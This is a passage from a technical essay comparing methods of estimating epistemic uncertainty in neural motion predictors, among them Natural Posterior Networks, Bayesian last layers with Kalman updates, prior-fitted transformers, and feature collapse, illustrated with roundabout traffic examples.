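The forecast widens as the evidence falls, which GNeVA's loss could not ensure. But most of the extra width counts as noise, because the epistemic share is again $1/(\beta+1)$, or only 9% at $n(x)=9$. A warning system therefore has to monitor $n(x)$ directly.

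A density must integrate to one, so raising the evidence at some inputs lowers it elsewhere. A network that predicts $\beta$ freely does so without this constraint. Charpentier and colleagues also prove that, with a ReLU encoder, the evidence falls to zero as an input moves far from the training data in almost any direction. The forecast then returns to the prior. Like the theorem of Hein and colleagues, this result applies only to inputs that can grow without limit.

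The design can provide *relative* evidence, with more for common kinds of road than for rare ones. Despite its name, $n(x)$ is not a number of recordings. A thousand recordings and a million recordings from the same roads have the same density, so they give the same evidence unless the engineer changes $C$. The density also depends on the units of the features, so doubling each of 16 features divides it by 65,536. Charpentier and colleagues scale $C$ with the number of features because this worked well in their experiments.

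Even that is true only to the extent that the flow remains a density model. The main phase of training adjusts the encoder, predictor and flow together, using a loss with the same weakness as the losses used for predicted evidence. Before and after that phase, Charpentier and colleagues fit the flow to the features alone by maximum likelihood, which should bring it back towards the true density.

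Their tests included the task of estimating depth from indoor photographs, with outdoor driving scenes as unfamiliar inputs. The detection scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, in per cent:

| Method | Depth error | Driving scenes, epistemic score | Driving scenes, aleatoric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 47.0 cm | 84.9 | 98.1 |
| Deep evidential regression | 28.9 cm | 62.7 | 56.6 |
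| Natural Posterior Network | 29.7 cm | 93.2 | 98.9 |

The density-based evidence detected driving scenes far better than the evidence that deep evidential regression predicts, and the two methods' predictions were almost equally accurate. The aleatoric score detected these scenes better still, which fits the arithmetic above, since low evidence also mixes the prior's broad noise into the forecast.

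The results against ensembles were mixed. When Charpentier and colleagues forecast bicycle rentals and held out whole seasons, their network scored 55 for recognising winter, compared with 42 for an ensemble. The margins for spring and autumn were smaller. When the models were trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble was better at recognising photographs of house numbers, scoring 82.5 to the network's 77.8.

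Charpentier and colleagues also combine several such networks by adding their evidence. If five networks learn from the same ten recordings, the sum counts each recording five times, for a total of fifty. On a robot-arm dataset, combining networks this way increased the calibration error from 2.0 to 5.5. Double counting would have that effect, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes.

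More recent evidence is discouraging. PostNet, the direct forerunner of the Natural Posterior Network, was one of the two evidential methods that did badly in the 2026 ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues. That result may not carry over to the Natural Posterior Network, because it fits only one density, while PostNet fits one for each of ImageNet's thousand classes. But the two methods performed similarly in most of Charpentier and colleagues' own tests, so we would need to test the newer one before concluding that it scales well.

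### A posterior over the last layer

Another approach keeps the exact count and applies it to the network's final step. The last layer of most predictors is linear: it multiplies the features by weights $w$ and adds up the results. If the features are fixed and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known, a Gaussian prior on $w$ with covariance $S_0$ is conjugate, and after $N$ recordings

$$S_N^{-1}=S_0^{-1}+\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^{\top},\qquad \operatorname{Var}[y\mid x]=\sigma^2+\phi(x)^{\top}S_N\,\phi(x).$$

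Every recording adds one term to the sum, so the posterior has a separate count for each direction in feature space. With a single feature that always equals 1, the formula reduces to the familiar $\beta+N$.

Suppose a forecast uses two features, a constant 1 and a number $c$ that is 0 at large roundabouts and 1 at miniature ones. Let the noise variance be 1 and the prior variance of each weight be 9. After 10,000 cars at large roundabouts, the epistemic variance there is 0.0001. These cars provide no data about the second weight, so the epistemic variance at a miniature roundabout is about 9, a standard deviation of 3 metres. One recorded car at a miniature roundabout reduces it to 0.9. The last layer would therefore pass the test of removing one kind of road if $c$ is among the features.

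Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train such a layer together with the rest of the network. Their method needs no sampling and a single pass, and its cost grows with the square of the last layer's width. They report better accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than their baselines. With posterior mean $m$ and covariance $S$ for the weights, the quantity to maximise is

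$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\log\mathcal N\big(y_n\mid m^{\top}\phi(x_n),\sigma^2\big)-\frac{\phi(x_n)^{\top}S\,\phi(x_n)}{2\sigma^2}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

For fixed features and a full matrix $S$, setting the derivative with respect to $S$ to zero gives the $S_N$ above. Maximizing this ELBO gives the right observation count because all recordings share one posterior over $w$, so the penalty applies only once, whereas GNeVA applies it once per scene.

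The difference is easy to lose in practice. Networks learn from small batches of $B$ recordings, so engineers multiply the batch's sum by $N/B$ to estimate the sum over the full dataset. The formula in *Flexible Bayesian Last Layer Models Using Implicit Priors and Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (2024) multiplies the penalty by $N/B$ as well. This is probably a misprint, but code that followed it would make the posterior as wide as if there were only $B$ recordings. With 10,000 recordings and batches of 100, that would understate the evidence a hundredfold.

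An exact last layer doesn't account for uncertainty in the layers below, because the formula treats their features as known even though they were learned from the same recordings. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that variational last layers capture uncertainty only in the linear readout and predict it poorly where data is sparse. It also notes that the forecast is Gaussian, with no skew or heavy tails. For a roundabout, it matters more that a Gaussian has only one peak and so can't give each exit its own. Giving each exit its own last layer would bring back the problem of unknown assignments.

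### Updating while the car drives

Each update is a small calculation, so a predictor can keep updating after deployment. Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone (2022), in *Expanding the Deployment Envelope of Behavior Prediction via Adaptive Meta-Learning*, built this into a motion predictor based on Trajectron++, an earlier recurrent network. At every time step, the predictor forecasts a road user's next movement, then corrects its last layer using the movement observed.

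The correction is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that changes over time. With $\Phi$ for the matrix of features, $\bar w$ and $S$ for the current mean and covariance of the weights, and $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ for the noise covariance, it computes

$$G=S\Phi^{\top}\big(\Phi S\Phi^{\top}+\Sigma_\varepsilon\big)^{-1},\qquad \bar w\leftarrow\bar w+G\,(y-\Phi\bar w),\qquad S\leftarrow S-G\,\Phi S .$$

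Before each correction, the filter adds a drift covariance to $S$, because the right weights may change as traffic changes. Take one feature equal to 1, a noise variance of 1 and an initial variance of 9. Without drift, the first two observations reduce the variance to 0.90 and then 0.47. With a drift variance of 0.1 per step, the variance never falls below about 0.27, which is more than four observations would leave without drift. The variance therefore mainly reflects the number of recent observations, since the filter gradually discounts older ones.

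Ivanovic and colleagues adapt the filter to traffic in two further ways. The network also outputs the noise covariance, so an erratic movement changes the weights less than a steady one. During training, they run the updates as they would happen on the road and backpropagate through them, so the network learns features and a prior that let the last layer learn quickly.

The updates are exact only for the next step, where the forecast is a single Gaussian. For longer paths, the predictor draws weights and movements at random and feeds them back through the network. This sampling produces several modes, but the forecast no longer has a closed form. The formula also assumes independent noise, but ten movements of one car within a second are closely related, so the posterior may shrink too fast.

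Ivanovic and colleagues trained a network on each of five sets of pedestrian recordings and tested it on the other four. The average error over these pairings was 0.59 metres, compared with 0.96 for the best earlier method. Most of that gain came without updating, since the same network with its last layer held at the prior had an error of 0.63. Updating slightly increased the error in at least five pairings. The earlier method was still more accurate on the ETH scene when the training data came from any of the three scenes recorded in Cyprus.

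Updating helped more when the predictor could watch a pedestrian for longer. In one test, a predictor trained on a shopping street was used at a hotel entrance. Updating its Bayesian layer cut the median error by over 90%, almost to the level of a model trained at the hotel, while gradient-based fine-tuning of the original network cut it by 40% in the same time. Fine-tuning also made the uncertainty estimates less reliable as the network overfitted, but the Bayesian layer stayed well calibrated.

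The harder test moved a predictor from nuScenes to recordings that the company Lyft made in another city with different map markings. After 200 Bayesian updates on Lyft data, the predictor assigned the true paths a higher likelihood than it did after fine-tuning the whole network. Switching to fine-tuning after 100 Bayesian updates worked even better. When the predictor had to adapt to each vehicle while the vehicle was driving, fine-tuning the whole network was slightly more accurate but too slow to run in real time.

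Some of this success may be because the two datasets differ in a way that is easy to correct. The nuScenes recordings have two frames per second and Lyft's have ten, so the transferred predictor at first overshot. A linear layer can correct such an error largely by shrinking its outputs. Learning that drivers cut across a painted island is harder, because the next tenth of a second contains little information about which exit a car will take. Still, the method needs no labelled data from the new place, and in one example the forecast started broad and narrowed around the true path after one second of observation.

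### Reading a whole dataset at once

A network can also learn to map a dataset to its posterior predictive. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2022) draw artificial datasets from a chosen prior and train a transformer to predict the rest of each dataset from part of it. The average log loss is lowest when the transformer's output equals the posterior predictive under that prior.

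The network's input includes the number of observations, so it can learn how uncertainty should fall as data accumulates. If the artificial datasets were exits drawn from the Normal–Wishart prior of the earlier example, an ideal network would return the same Student-t forecasts as the exact updates. The prior does not have to be conjugate, because the engineer only needs to simulate from it.

Ivanovic and colleagues object that general sequence-reading networks need huge amounts of data to learn how to learn. Simulation can easily supply that data, but the prior that generates the simulated datasets must then cover the real ones. If no simulated dataset resembles traffic at a miniature roundabout, real recordings of that traffic are themselves out of distribution for the network.

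### Where density misleads

An input can have a high density even when few recordings lie near it. If 16 features follow independent standard Gaussians, the density at the centre is about 3,000 times the density at a typical training input, yet only one input in 16 million lies within a distance of 1 from the centre. A density model would therefore give enormous evidence to an unfamiliar scene whose features are all near average.

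Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that densities of raw images are unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar ones, so they use a small number of learned features. Linderman and colleagues' ratio offers further protection because stretching the feature space changes $p(\phi\mid\text{data}_k)$ and $p(\phi)$ by the same factor, which cancels. On CIFAR-100, replacing the plain Mahalanobis distance with the relative one, which subtracts a background term, raised the score for near images from 58.9 to 80.2.

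### When the features hide the difference

No statistical model on top of the features can distinguish two inputs with identical features. If the network maps a miniature roundabout to the same $\phi$ as a large one, the class probabilities, the density and the last layer's variance will be the same for both, so the miniature roundabout will appear as familiar as the large one. Researchers call this feature collapse. In the two-feature example, a network that dropped $c$ would give the miniature roundabout an epistemic variance of 0.0001 instead of 9.

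Ordinary training encourages this loss because it only rewards keeping information that improves forecasts on the training data. If every roundabout in that data has a raised island, the island's height doesn't improve the forecasts. Charpentier and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network trained to recognise shapes would probably not detect a change of colour. They think it is reasonable for the definition of "unfamiliar" to depend on the task. That is reasonable for colour, which has no bearing on shape, but an island's height is relevant to forecasting traffic, because cars drive differently when the island is flat.

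Engineers can train the network so that its features retain more information about the input, for example by requiring it to reconstruct the input or by limiting how much its layers can shrink distances between inputs. Both methods preserve irrelevant differences along with important ones. Linderman and colleagues note that rankings on OpenOOD change with the network that supplies the features.

### When an accurate posterior does worse

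A posterior over *all* the weights would seem to remove the dependence on fixed features. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came close to computing one in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using 512 specialised processors and tens of thousands of passes through the training data, according to Charpentier and colleagues. The resulting networks did better than ordinary ones on familiar images, but surprisingly badly on images with added noise or blur.

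Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained why later that year, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The data doesn't constrain the weights attached to that pixel, so their posterior equals their prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them to zero instead. If noise brightens the pixel in a test image, the ordinary network's output doesn't change, but the output of each network drawn from the posterior changes in a different random way, and averaging them blurs the forecast.

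The same behaviour produced the last layer's useful warning. The feature $c$ was also zero throughout training, and the prior variance of 9 on its weight widened the forecast at the miniature roundabout. If $c$ were instead a faulty pixel with no bearing on traffic, the forecast would needlessly widen by the same amount, and nothing in the training data would distinguish the two cases.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior with little variance in the directions where the training inputs hardly vary. In the example, reducing the variance of the second weight from 9 to 0.01 would remove almost all of the faulty pixel's effect on the predictor. It would also reduce the epistemic standard deviation at the miniature roundabout from 3 metres to 10 centimetres.
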